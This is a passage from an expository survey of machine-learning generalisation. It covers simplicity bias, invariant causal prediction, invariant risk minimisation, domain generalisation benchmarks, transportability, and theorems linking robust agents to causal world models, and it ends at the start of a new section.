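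Most standard learning methods need a second input besides data. Empirical risk minimisation needs a class of predictors, and Bayesian methods need a prior distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we should judge a method relative to this second input. Given a suitable class and enough data, minimising the training error yields nearly the best predictor in the class, while maximising it does not. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they add that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that different inferences can rest on different assumptions. They admit that each of these local assumptions needs its own justification, which may lead to a regress.

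This is a good answer to the claim that all methods are equally justified, but it does not help someone choose between the sleep rule and the coffee rule from the first section, since a class may contain both. Aguilar and colleagues make a related point about extrapolation. Assuming the true function is smooth is enough to escape the no-free-lunch theorems, but not to choose between the sine and its Taylor polynomial, since both are smooth.

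### Simplicity as a means to reliable learning

Learning theory provides one argument for simplicity that does not assume the truth is simple. Sterkenburg (2026) sets it out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* for predictors that give yes-or-no answers. Here, a class of predictors is simple if it cannot fit arbitrary labels. For instance, no rule of the form "anxious if you sleep less than t hours" can label a short sleeper calm and a longer sleeper anxious, whereas a sufficiently flexible curve can match any labels.

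If a class is simple enough for the size of the sample, then with high probability the training error of every predictor in it is within some small ε of its true error. Let ĥ be the predictor with the lowest training error and h* the one with the lowest true error. Then

true error of ĥ ≤ training error of ĥ + ε ≤ training error of h* + ε ≤ true error of h* + 2ε

A very flexible class has no such guarantee, because some of its members will fit the sample by luck. Simplicity is therefore a means to reliable learning. Sterkenburg extends the argument to *regularisation*, which uses a simpler class even though the fit is somewhat worse.

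The argument assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so it gives no reason to prefer the sleep rule to the coffee rule, or one Markov equivalent graph to another. It justifies choosing simpler models only as a way to avoid fitting chance patterns in a sample.

### Which functions neural networks prefer

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions even without explicit regularisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied networks that classify seven-bit strings. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to classify the 128 possible strings, and most have no short description. Yet networks with random weights produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. Increasing the spread of the initial weights weakened this preference, and the trained networks then generalised worse when the target function was simple.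 The preference for simple functions may therefore explain part of the success of neural networks on real data.

A bias toward simplicity does harm when the training data contain a simple feature that later stops predicting the answer. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a photograph of a car or a truck in the other. The 0 always appeared with a car and the 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks relied on the digit alone. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, although the photographs still matched the correct labels. The language models that turned statements into questions by moving the first auxiliary made a similar mistake, because the simpler rule also fit their training examples.

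A function that seems simple to a person may not be simple for a network to express. The sine and its Taylor polynomial both have short formulas, but when Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on raw values of one or the other, the networks failed to continue either function outside the training range. The predictions of networks trained on the sine eventually levelled off. Like Goodman's vocabulary, a network's units affect which functions are easy to express. Because these units flatten out for large inputs, they can easily express a curve that levels off but not a wave that goes on forever.

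## Learning from several environments and from interventions

Several causal models fit the sleep survey. We can't determine whether sleep affects anxiety or anxiety affects sleep from an assumption that treats them alike, but we sometimes can by adding a second survey from a place where people sleep worse.

### A second town

Suppose the original survey comes from town A, where half the people sleep badly. In town B, next to an airport, 80% do. Researchers repeat the survey there and find that 80% of bad sleepers and 20% of good sleepers are anxious, the same percentages as in town A.

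If poor sleep causes anxiety, the larger share of bad sleepers in B is enough on its own to explain the difference between the towns. If anxiety causes poor sleep, three things must have changed from A to B. The share of anxious people must have risen from 50% to 68%, the share of anxious people who sleep badly from 80% to 94%, and the share of calm people who sleep badly from 20% to 50%. These changes would also have to balance exactly to keep the share of anxious people among bad sleepers at 80%.

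The two surveys alone do not exclude such a coincidence. They do exclude it if we assume that the airport affects anxiety only through sleep and that the towns are otherwise alike. Town B would then have no more anxious people than town A if anxiety caused poor sleep, or if job strain caused both. So this method also needs an assumption, but it is about what differs between the towns, and people who know the towns may be able to judge it.

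### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It relies on the fact that an outcome's distribution given all its direct causes is the same in every environment that leaves the outcome's own mechanism alone. The researcher chooses an outcome and a list of possible causes, and then takes three steps:

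1. For every set of inputs, including the empty set, test whether the outcome's distribution given those inputs is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Return the inputs that belong to every remaining set.

Suppose the surveys also record who saw a doctor last month. In town A, 60% of anxious people and 20% of calm people did. In town B, doctors invite people at random, so 40% of both groups did. With anxiety as the outcome, there are four sets to test:

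| Inputs | Group compared | Anxious in A | Anxious in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | everyone | 50% | 68% | fails |
| Sleep | bad sleepers | 80% | 80% | passes |
| Doctor | people who saw a doctor | 75% | 68% | fails |
| Sleep and doctor | bad sleepers who saw a doctor | 92% | 80% | fails |

The rates for good sleepers also match, at 20%, so the algorithm returns sleep as a cause of anxiety. If doctors in B worked as they do in A, the set with both inputs would also pass, but the algorithm would still return only sleep, because one of the passing sets would not include doctor visits.

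The last step limits the risk of false claims. Let α be the highest probability with which a test rejects a set that should pass. The set of true direct causes then passes with probability at least 1 − α. If it passes, no variable outside it can belong to every remaining set, so the algorithm outputs a false cause with probability at most α. This guarantee does not require faithfulness or knowledge of which variables differ between the environments.

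The drawback is that the algorithm may return nothing. If there is only one environment, the empty set passes, so no input belongs to every passing set. The result is also empty if two passing sets share no input. In data on yeast, the activity of one gene varied more when researchers had knocked out other genes, so the empty set failed. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, so the set containing only that gene passed. The algorithm could therefore return either that gene alone or nothing.

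With p inputs there are 2ᵖ sets to test, so 20 inputs require about a million tests. Peters and colleagues suggest shortening the list of inputs first. For linear models, they also offer a quick test that fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment.

How much the environments must differ to identify an outcome's direct causes depends on the graph. In linear Gaussian systems without hidden variables, intervening separately on every variable except the outcome is enough, provided each intervention moves the variable away from its usual mean. A single intervention is enough to identify all the direct causes if it changes one that all the others influence, unless the coefficients happen to cancel. Intervening on an effect of the outcome only rules out that effect as a cause.

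Researchers can also create environments by splitting a single dataset, but they must not split it by anything the outcome influences. They could safely split the sleep survey by age, but not by doctor visits, because anxiety influences how often people see a doctor. That split would concentrate anxious people in one half, so the distribution of anxiety given sleep would differ between the halves even though sleep is the only cause. A random split avoids this problem but doesn't help identify the cause, because both halves follow the same distribution.

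### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching through sets of inputs does not work for photographs, because single pixels are not meaningful causes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% in pictures from another, the link between cows and grass varies. This variation suggests that the link may not hold elsewhere, but pooling the pictures from both countries hides it.

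Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Let Φ be a function that turns an input into features, w a classifier that turns features into a prediction, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

This is hard to compute, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ as the whole predictor and fixes w at the number 1:

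minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

If scaling the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the method adds a penalty, weighted by λ. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

A linear example of theirs shows why training error alone cannot find the invariant predictor. In terms of sleep, let anxiety equal sleep loss plus noise, and let use of medical care equal anxiety plus noise of variance 1. Sleep loss and the noise in anxiety both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least squares then gives:

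| Inputs | Weights, variance 10 | Weights, variance 20 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| Medical care | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both, in that order | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on sleep loss has the same weight in both environments, but its error is more than ten times as large as the errors of the other two. If a health reform changed who uses medical care, those errors could grow without limit.

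The best-known test of IRM uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, with a random 25% of labels flipped. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. The digit's shape therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, while colour is more accurate than shape in training but usually wrong in the test.

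| Predictor | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM came close to the network that never saw colour, although nobody had told it which feature to ignore.

### How many environments it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that in linear problems, invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The number of training environments required grows with the number of dimensions, although two were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear problems.

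*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper condition. In its model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called environmental features, relate to it differently across environments. If everything is linear and the data are unlimited, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM constraint with lower training error, so IRM selects it instead.

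Two features are enough to see why. Suppose that colour and background each have a score, with noise of variance 1, and that images labelled 1 have these average scores (images with the other label have the opposite ones):

| Environment | Colour | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Possible third | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Test | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each score relates differently to the label in the two training environments, but their sum relates to it in the same way in both. A predictor that uses the sum therefore looks invariant, but it points to the wrong label in the test environment. Training on the third environment as well would show that the sum is not invariant, and no other combination of the two scores would be invariant across all three. The coloured digits have one environmental feature and two environments, which may be why IRM did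 well on them. Ordinary photographs may have thousands of environmental features.

For nonlinear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs near the training data and every feature elsewhere. When there are many environmental features, almost all training examples fall in the region where it uses only the invariant ones, so its penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is nearly always wrong. The construction resembles adding a function that is zero on the data, as in the section on extrapolation. The theorem shows that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

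Training can also fail more simply, because a predictor that ignores its input trivially satisfies the constraint. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that one implementation of IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on the coloured digits in both training and testing, which is the loss from giving every image a probability of 50%. The paper's replacement for IRM had a test loss of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for a predictor built to use the right feature. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), IRM can miss invariances even in simple problems and do worse than ERM.

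### Benchmarks against empirical risk minimisation

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, soon tested it on a wider range of images. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), is about *domain generalisation*, which means learning from several environments, or domains, to predict in an unseen one. They compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM, on seven image collections. In one collection, the domains are photographs, cartoons, sketches and art. Each time, they hid one domain, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

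With careful tuning, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. The best alternative, which makes the features' means and covariances match across domains, reached 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point, whichever of three procedures the researchers used to choose settings such as λ. But the choice of procedure mattered a great deal for the coloured digits:

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, digits | IRM, digits | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven |
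|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM clearly beat ERM on the digits only when the researchers chose its settings with images from the test domain, which nobody has in practice. Networks that use colour do better on held-out images from the training domains, so choosing settings with those images tends to favour ones that let the network use colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

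These results do not show that invariance is useless. Most of the collections have only a few domains, far fewer than the number of environmental features photographs are likely to have, so the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues gives little reason to expect IRM to succeed on them. Average error can also hide high error in some domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of one predictor with an error of 30% in every domain and another with no errors in half the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though its worst-case error is 50%. The next section discusses whether the benchmarks reward causal features at all.

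Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with the 2020 result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the same pattern on WILDS, another benchmark of distribution shifts, and adds that even methods with access to unlabelled test data often fail to beat ERM. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative objective was significantly better than ERM, and several were significantly worse in one of the two test set-ups. The strongest competitor, ERM++, had a non-significant average gain of 0.8 points.

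*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an exception, a method that beats ERM and most other baselines on average. The method minimises the error level that a predictor should stay below in a chosen share of domains.

Small gains are hard to interpret, because repeating an experiment can change the scores just as much. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran two methods on photographs of wild animals from different locations. ERM scored 49.0%, up from 46.1% in an earlier benchmark. A variant called IB-ERM scored 50.3%, well below the 56.4% in its original paper. The two ERM results differed by 2.9 percentage points, while the two methods differed by only 1.3 points in the rerun. On a collection of household and office objects, IB-ERM did slightly worse than ERM.

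### Marking what differs between settings

Researchers use invariance methods to try to learn from data what stays the same across settings, whereas the theory of *transportability* starts from what they already know about the differences. They draw a *selection diagram*, which is a causal graph with a marker pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between two settings. A variable without a marker has the same mechanism in both. A quantity in the new setting is transportable if the diagram and the available data determine it.

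Suppose planners in town C know that 70% of people there sleep badly but have no data on anxiety. If poor sleep causes anxiety, there is no hidden common cause, and the only marker points to sleep, they can combine the old mechanism with the new share of bad sleepers:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% anxious

If another marker points to anxiety, perhaps because C has an unusually good counselling service, this calculation is no longer valid, and more surveys from A and B would not help.

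A diagram can also show that some effects of the outcome are safe to use as inputs. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, by Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, gives an example in which ten yes/no causes determine an outcome Y, which noise then flips in 20% of cases. In the two training domains, a variable W indicates almost perfectly whether noise has flipped Y, but in the new domain W is uninformative. A third input, Z, is an effect of Y that copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise, in every domain.

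| Inputs | Error in domain 1 | Error in domain 2 | Error in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor with the lowest training errors fails in the new domain. The causal predictor is stable, but the one that uses Z is much more accurate. This does not contradict the earlier result that direct causes give the best worst-case performance, because that result allowed arbitrary interventions on the inputs, and here the mechanism for Z cannot change. The training errors alone are not enough to justify trusting Z over W.

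### Bounding the error in a new setting

When the diagram and the data do not determine a predictor's error, they may still limit it. *Partial transportability* means finding the predictor's highest error across all models that fit both.

In another example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, X and Y are yes/no variables, X affects Y, and a hidden cause affects both. The rule "Y is the opposite of X" is wrong about 11% of the time in one training domain and 6% in another. A new domain has the same mechanism for Y as the first and the same mechanism for X as the second. Since both mechanisms occur in training, one might expect the rule to keep working.

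To find the worst case, we can sort people into eight types. Each type combines a value of X, 0 or 1, with one of four ways Y can respond to X: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The data from each domain and the mechanisms that domains share give linear equations for the proportions of these types. A computer can then find the proportions that satisfy the equations and make the error as large as possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this maximum is a tight bound, meaning that some model consistent with the data and the shared mechanisms reaches it. In this example, the bound is about 96%. The error can be this high because the equations do not determine how the hidden cause links people's X to the way their Y responds to X in the new domain.

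For larger problems, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks and search for the worst case by gradient descent. They also propose a procedure for finding the predictor with the best worst-case performance. All these guarantees depend on the diagram. Leaving out a marker is an assumption about a place with no outcome data, so researchers usually cannot test it in advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that every domain generalisation method, including ERM, relies on some untestable assumption of invariance.

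### What randomisation settles

A randomised experiment deliberately creates a new environment. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each volunteer and keep the volunteer awake if it lands heads. The coin replaces the equation for sleep, so anxiety, job strain and every other cause, measured or not, can no longer influence who sleeps badly. If the two groups then differ in anxiety by more than chance would explain, the treatment must have caused the difference.

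Of the three models in the first section, only the one in which poor sleep causes anxiety predicts such a difference. If the researchers find no difference, they would need an experiment on anxiety to distinguish the other two models. They must also keep people awake in a way that does not itself make them anxious. The comparison of towns relied on a similar assumption, that the airport affected anxiety only through sleep.

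With more variables, the number of experiments needed depends on how many variables each experiment may randomise. In 2005 and 2006, Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved bounds for systems with no hidden common causes and no loops, assuming faithfulness. If each experiment randomises one variable, n − 1 experiments are enough to identify the graph on n variables, and in the worst case that many are necessary. They are enough because randomising a variable reveals the direction of every arrow that touches it, and every arrow touches at least one of any n − 1 variables.

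If an experiment can randomise many variables independently at the same time, about log₂ n + 1 experiments are enough for n variables. To find the direction of an arrow, we need an experiment that randomises one of its ends but not the other. We can number the variables in binary and, in the k-th experiment, randomise those whose k-th digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them but not the other. If observational data already show which variables are adjacent, ten variables take four experiments instead of nine.

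Without faithfulness, more experiments may be needed. In Emadi's layered models, described in the section on hidden causes, observational data give no information about the arrows between the two layers of m variables. Identifying these arrows takes m experiments in the worst case (ten for a model with 21 variables), even if each experiment gives the exact resulting distribution.

### What experiments leave open

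Even a randomised experiment does not determine what happens at untested values, such as 3 hours of sleep in a study covering 5 to 9 hours, or a third dose in a trial of two doses.

Results may also fail to carry over to a different way of changing the same variable. An experiment that keeps people awake with bright light can measure how lost sleep affects anxiety, but it would miss part of the effect of night flights if aircraft noise also makes people anxious directly.

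Applying a trial's result to another population is a transportability problem. Suppose bad nights raise the share of anxious people by 40 percentage points among people under 40 and by 80 points among older people. The average effect in a trial with equal numbers from each group would be 60 points. In a town where three quarters of people are under 40, the effect would be 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50 points, if the town differs from the trial only in its mix of ages. Researchers can make this correction only if they recorded the volunteers' ages and the trial included enough people in each age group.

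Counterfactual questions about particular people can also remain open (see the section on hidden causes). Emadi constructs models with n variables in which about n/2 bits of counterfactual information are missing even when we know the result of every experiment that sets variables to fixed values.

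## Whether good generalisation requires a causal model

Someone who knows every mechanism in a system, and which of them has changed, can work out the best prediction after a shift. Causal knowledge is therefore sufficient for good generalisation, but it may not be necessary, because a neural network might cope with new settings thanks to some other inductive bias. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that a causal model is necessary if the range of shifts is wide enough. However, in a 2024 comparison on 16 real prediction tasks, models that used only the causes of the outcome did worse in new settings than models that used all the available variables.

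### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt consider an agent, which could be a person or a program, that makes one decision to maximise a known payoff. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and must choose without retraining. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one. They prove that if the agent has zero regret after every intervention in a large set, its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff.

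The proof relies on finding the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent can bet that a randomly chosen resident of a town is anxious. It wins $6 if the resident is anxious and loses $4 otherwise, so the bet is worth taking if more than 40% of residents are anxious. We tell the agent that night flights will keep a random share q of residents awake, and that a drug will make everyone else calm. If a share p of people are anxious after bad nights, then a share qp of all residents will be anxious, and an optimal agent accepts the bet once qp exceeds 0.4. If the agent switches at q = 0.5, then p must be 0.8, as in the model where poor sleep causes anxiety. In the other two models from the first section, p is 0.5, so the agent would switch at q = 0.8.

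To learn whether sleep affects anxiety, we repeat the procedure with good nights. If the share of people who are anxious differs after good and bad nights, there must be a causal path from sleep to anxiety. Richens and Everitt then work backwards from the mechanism for anxiety, using bets under other interventions to find the mechanisms of its causes, then of the causes of those causes.

Real agents make mistakes, so we can recover p only approximately. If the agent's regret can be as high as 50 cents per bet, a switch at q = 0.5 implies that p lies between 0.7 and 0.9. With a limit of 5 cents, the range narrows to between 0.79 and 0.81. When the regret is small, the error in the recovered model is at most proportional to the regret, though very weak arrows can go undetected. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

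### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only when the decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff. A bet on anxiety meets this condition, but most control problems do not, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. The best decision must also depend on the distribution, because an agent with one choice that is always best has nothing to learn. The theorem allows for rare exceptions. For example, an agent that maximises the average payoff can ignore a variable that changes only the payoff's spread.

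The most demanding assumption is that the agent does well after interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, and after random mixtures of these interventions. An agent that copes with fewer of these shifts may need only part of the causal model.

The theorem relies heavily on the strong premise that the agent responds correctly to every intervention. Such an agent obviously has information about interventions, so the theorem could seem almost a tautology. The result is still a little surprising, because the agent's choices about a single payoff determine the causal relations among all the variables that influence it. But the theorem shows only that someone could reconstruct the causal model from those choices. The agent need not store anything that looks like a causal graph.

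The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. Rewarding an agent for doing well in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but Richens and Everitt point out that it still can't learn one that its training data do not identify. The two-model argument in the section on shifts shows that an agent trained only on the sleep survey can't tell whether to switch at q = 0.5 or q = 0.8. The theorem therefore implies that limits on learning causal structure also limit generalisation.

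### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A *world model* is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

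The proof again offers the agent a choice. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability P. The agent can succeed either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. A good agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. As k increases, its choice switches from blue to red near k = 100P, which reveals P. For any transition with probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

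√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, goals of 101 steps and δ = 0.5, this bound is 0.1. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent must therefore have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. The bound is less informative about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the same agent's error could be as high as 0.006, six times the probability.

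This result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the next step, its choices place no useful limits on the transition probabilities, because choosing the best next action requires only a ranking of the actions.

This theorem covers a wider range of decisions than the 2024 theorem but is less about causal structure. It concerns the effects of the agent's own actions in an environment whose rules never change. A model of those effects need not show which parts of a state cause which others, so the model may not help when someone else alters a mechanism.

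### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the advice people often draw from causal theory, which is to predict an outcome from its causes. They used 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train models on some and test them on others.

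With the help of published research, they sorted the features of each task. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causal. They counted obesity and diet only as "arguably causal", because having diabetes also affects people's weight and eating habits. High blood pressure was an effect. The groups differed greatly in size:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
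| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new ones, up to sampling error. Causal predictors did not lose less accuracy when they moved to a new domain, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more. Five tasks included features that were effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain every time. Invariant risk minimisation and four other causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

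Some of this gap reflects a lack of information. In seven tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the most common label, which is unsurprising if five features are compared with thousands. But the arguably causal sets were much larger, and they did not outperform the full set either. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Some clearly outperformed the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of those sets left out the skill that the question tested, even though that skill clearly affects the answer.

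Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the datasets did not meet the assumptions of the theory. Many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income task, were related to the outcome differently in the new domain, while many of the other features were related to it in almost the same way in both domains. Either some of the labels were wrong, or unmeasured variables influenced the outcome.

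They illustrate this with a simulation in which an outcome is related to a causal feature and to several non-causal ones. The strength s of the non-causal link is 1 in training, and in the test it either stays at 1 or reverses to −1. We can work out what happens in between for a version with one non-causal feature, where both features and the noise are independent and all variances and training coefficients are 1:

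| Non-causal link in the test (s) | Error using both features | Error using the causal feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Using both features is better as long as the non-causal link keeps more than half its strength.

*When Shift Happens* (2025) argues that hidden causes are another reason to keep non-causal features. Suppose that job strain raises anxiety but nobody measures it. Sick leave does not cause anxiety, but people with more strain take more of it, so it is evidence about strain. If strain is 2 units higher on average in a new town, and each unit raises the anxiety score by one point, predictions that ignore sick leave will be 2 points too low on average. If strain has variance 1, and sick leave equals strain plus noise with variance 0.25, a regression on sick leave corrects for 80% of the increase, so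 its predictions are only 0.4 points too low on average.

The comparison of features therefore doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem. An agent that knows the whole causal model would use effects as well as causes to make predictions. For example, it would use symptoms to predict a disease, and would adjust how it used them, or ignore them, when an intervention changed how the disease produces them.

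### Accuracy on the line

Many researchers have taken another finding as evidence that misleading features seldom matter in practice. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared large numbers of models on photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. Models with higher accuracy on data like their training data usually also had higher accuracy on shifted data. After a suitable rescaling, the points fell close to a straight line. The rescaling uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the models lie on a line with slope a if

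|Φ⁻¹(accuracy in distribution) − a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy out of distribution)| ≤ ε

for every model and some small ε. It stretches the scale near 100%, so that an improvement from 93% to 98% counts about as much as one from 50% to 69%.

This pattern is compatible with the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, in which copies of one image classifier had nearly equal test scores but performed differently on pixelated images. A trend across models of very different quality is little help in predicting how models that all score 76% on the standard test will differ on such images.

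In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the line reflects the choice of benchmarks more than the models. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading features, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen (2024) explains that, to meet this requirement, the misleading link must reverse or become sufficiently weak, as in the lower rows of the table above. Most of the leading benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper still show the line, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model ignores misleading features.

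Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would also do well at a second hospital where most of the X-rayed patients have already been treated. It would fail on undiagnosed patients, and a test at the second hospital would not reveal this.

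An average can also hide such failures within a benchmark. If a better model loses 1 percentage point on three quarters of the images and gains 5 points on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by half a point. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for parts of test sets where models with higher accuracy in distribution did worse, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. In a test set of 71,433 chest X-rays, the correlation between models' accuracy in distribution and their accuracy on the X-rays was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. In a collection of sketches used to test object recognition, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

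A search for bad subsets tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was weak on the images that models most often got wrong. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation. They do not show that anyone will use a model on a population like the selected subset, although this is more plausible for a subset with 77% of the X-rays than for one with 6% of the sketches.

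A negative correlation does not prove that models rely on misleading features either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one.

### Small shifts and large shifts

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret after every intervention, however extreme, while Nastl and Hardt's benchmarks measured average accuracy after a few naturally occurring shifts. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the most accurate rule in one domain is also the most accurate in the others, and finding it requires no causal knowledge. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, and in their simulations causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

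In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) quantify this for linear regression. They assume plenty of data from the old setting and a few labelled examples from the new one. Partial causal knowledge supplies a list of candidate predictors, each using features whose relation to the outcome may have stayed the same. For skin cancer, one candidate might use only the causes, and another might add a symptom whose relation to the disease may differ between populations.

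Let Δ be the gap in error between the best candidate model and the next best in the new setting. Choosing reliably between M candidates takes a number of labelled examples proportional to log(M)/Δ, and no method can choose reliably with many fewer. Large changes in the mechanisms produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful after large shifts. When the gap is small, a few examples are not enough to identify the best candidate, but choosing the next best adds little error.

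Researchers still disagree about how often damaging shifts occur. Nastl and Hardt think that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods do better, and suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues want benchmarks built around natural interventions such as a pandemic. This could become circular, because if a benchmark counts as good only when misleading features fail on it, success on good benchmarks cannot show that such failures are common. Showing how common they are would take a survey of shifts that occur when models are used, with the shifts chosen regardless of which method does well on them.

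Researchers also disagree about how stable causal relations are. Nastl and Hardt note that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California, and that social scientists consider such variation normal. Machlanski and colleagues would expect a mechanism to stay the same only if the model includes all of its inputs, and an unmeasured input, such as teachers' experience, could explain the difference between the states. This explanation may well be right, but a predictive model cannot use an unmeasured cause.

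## Whether scale and varied text resolve the ambiguity

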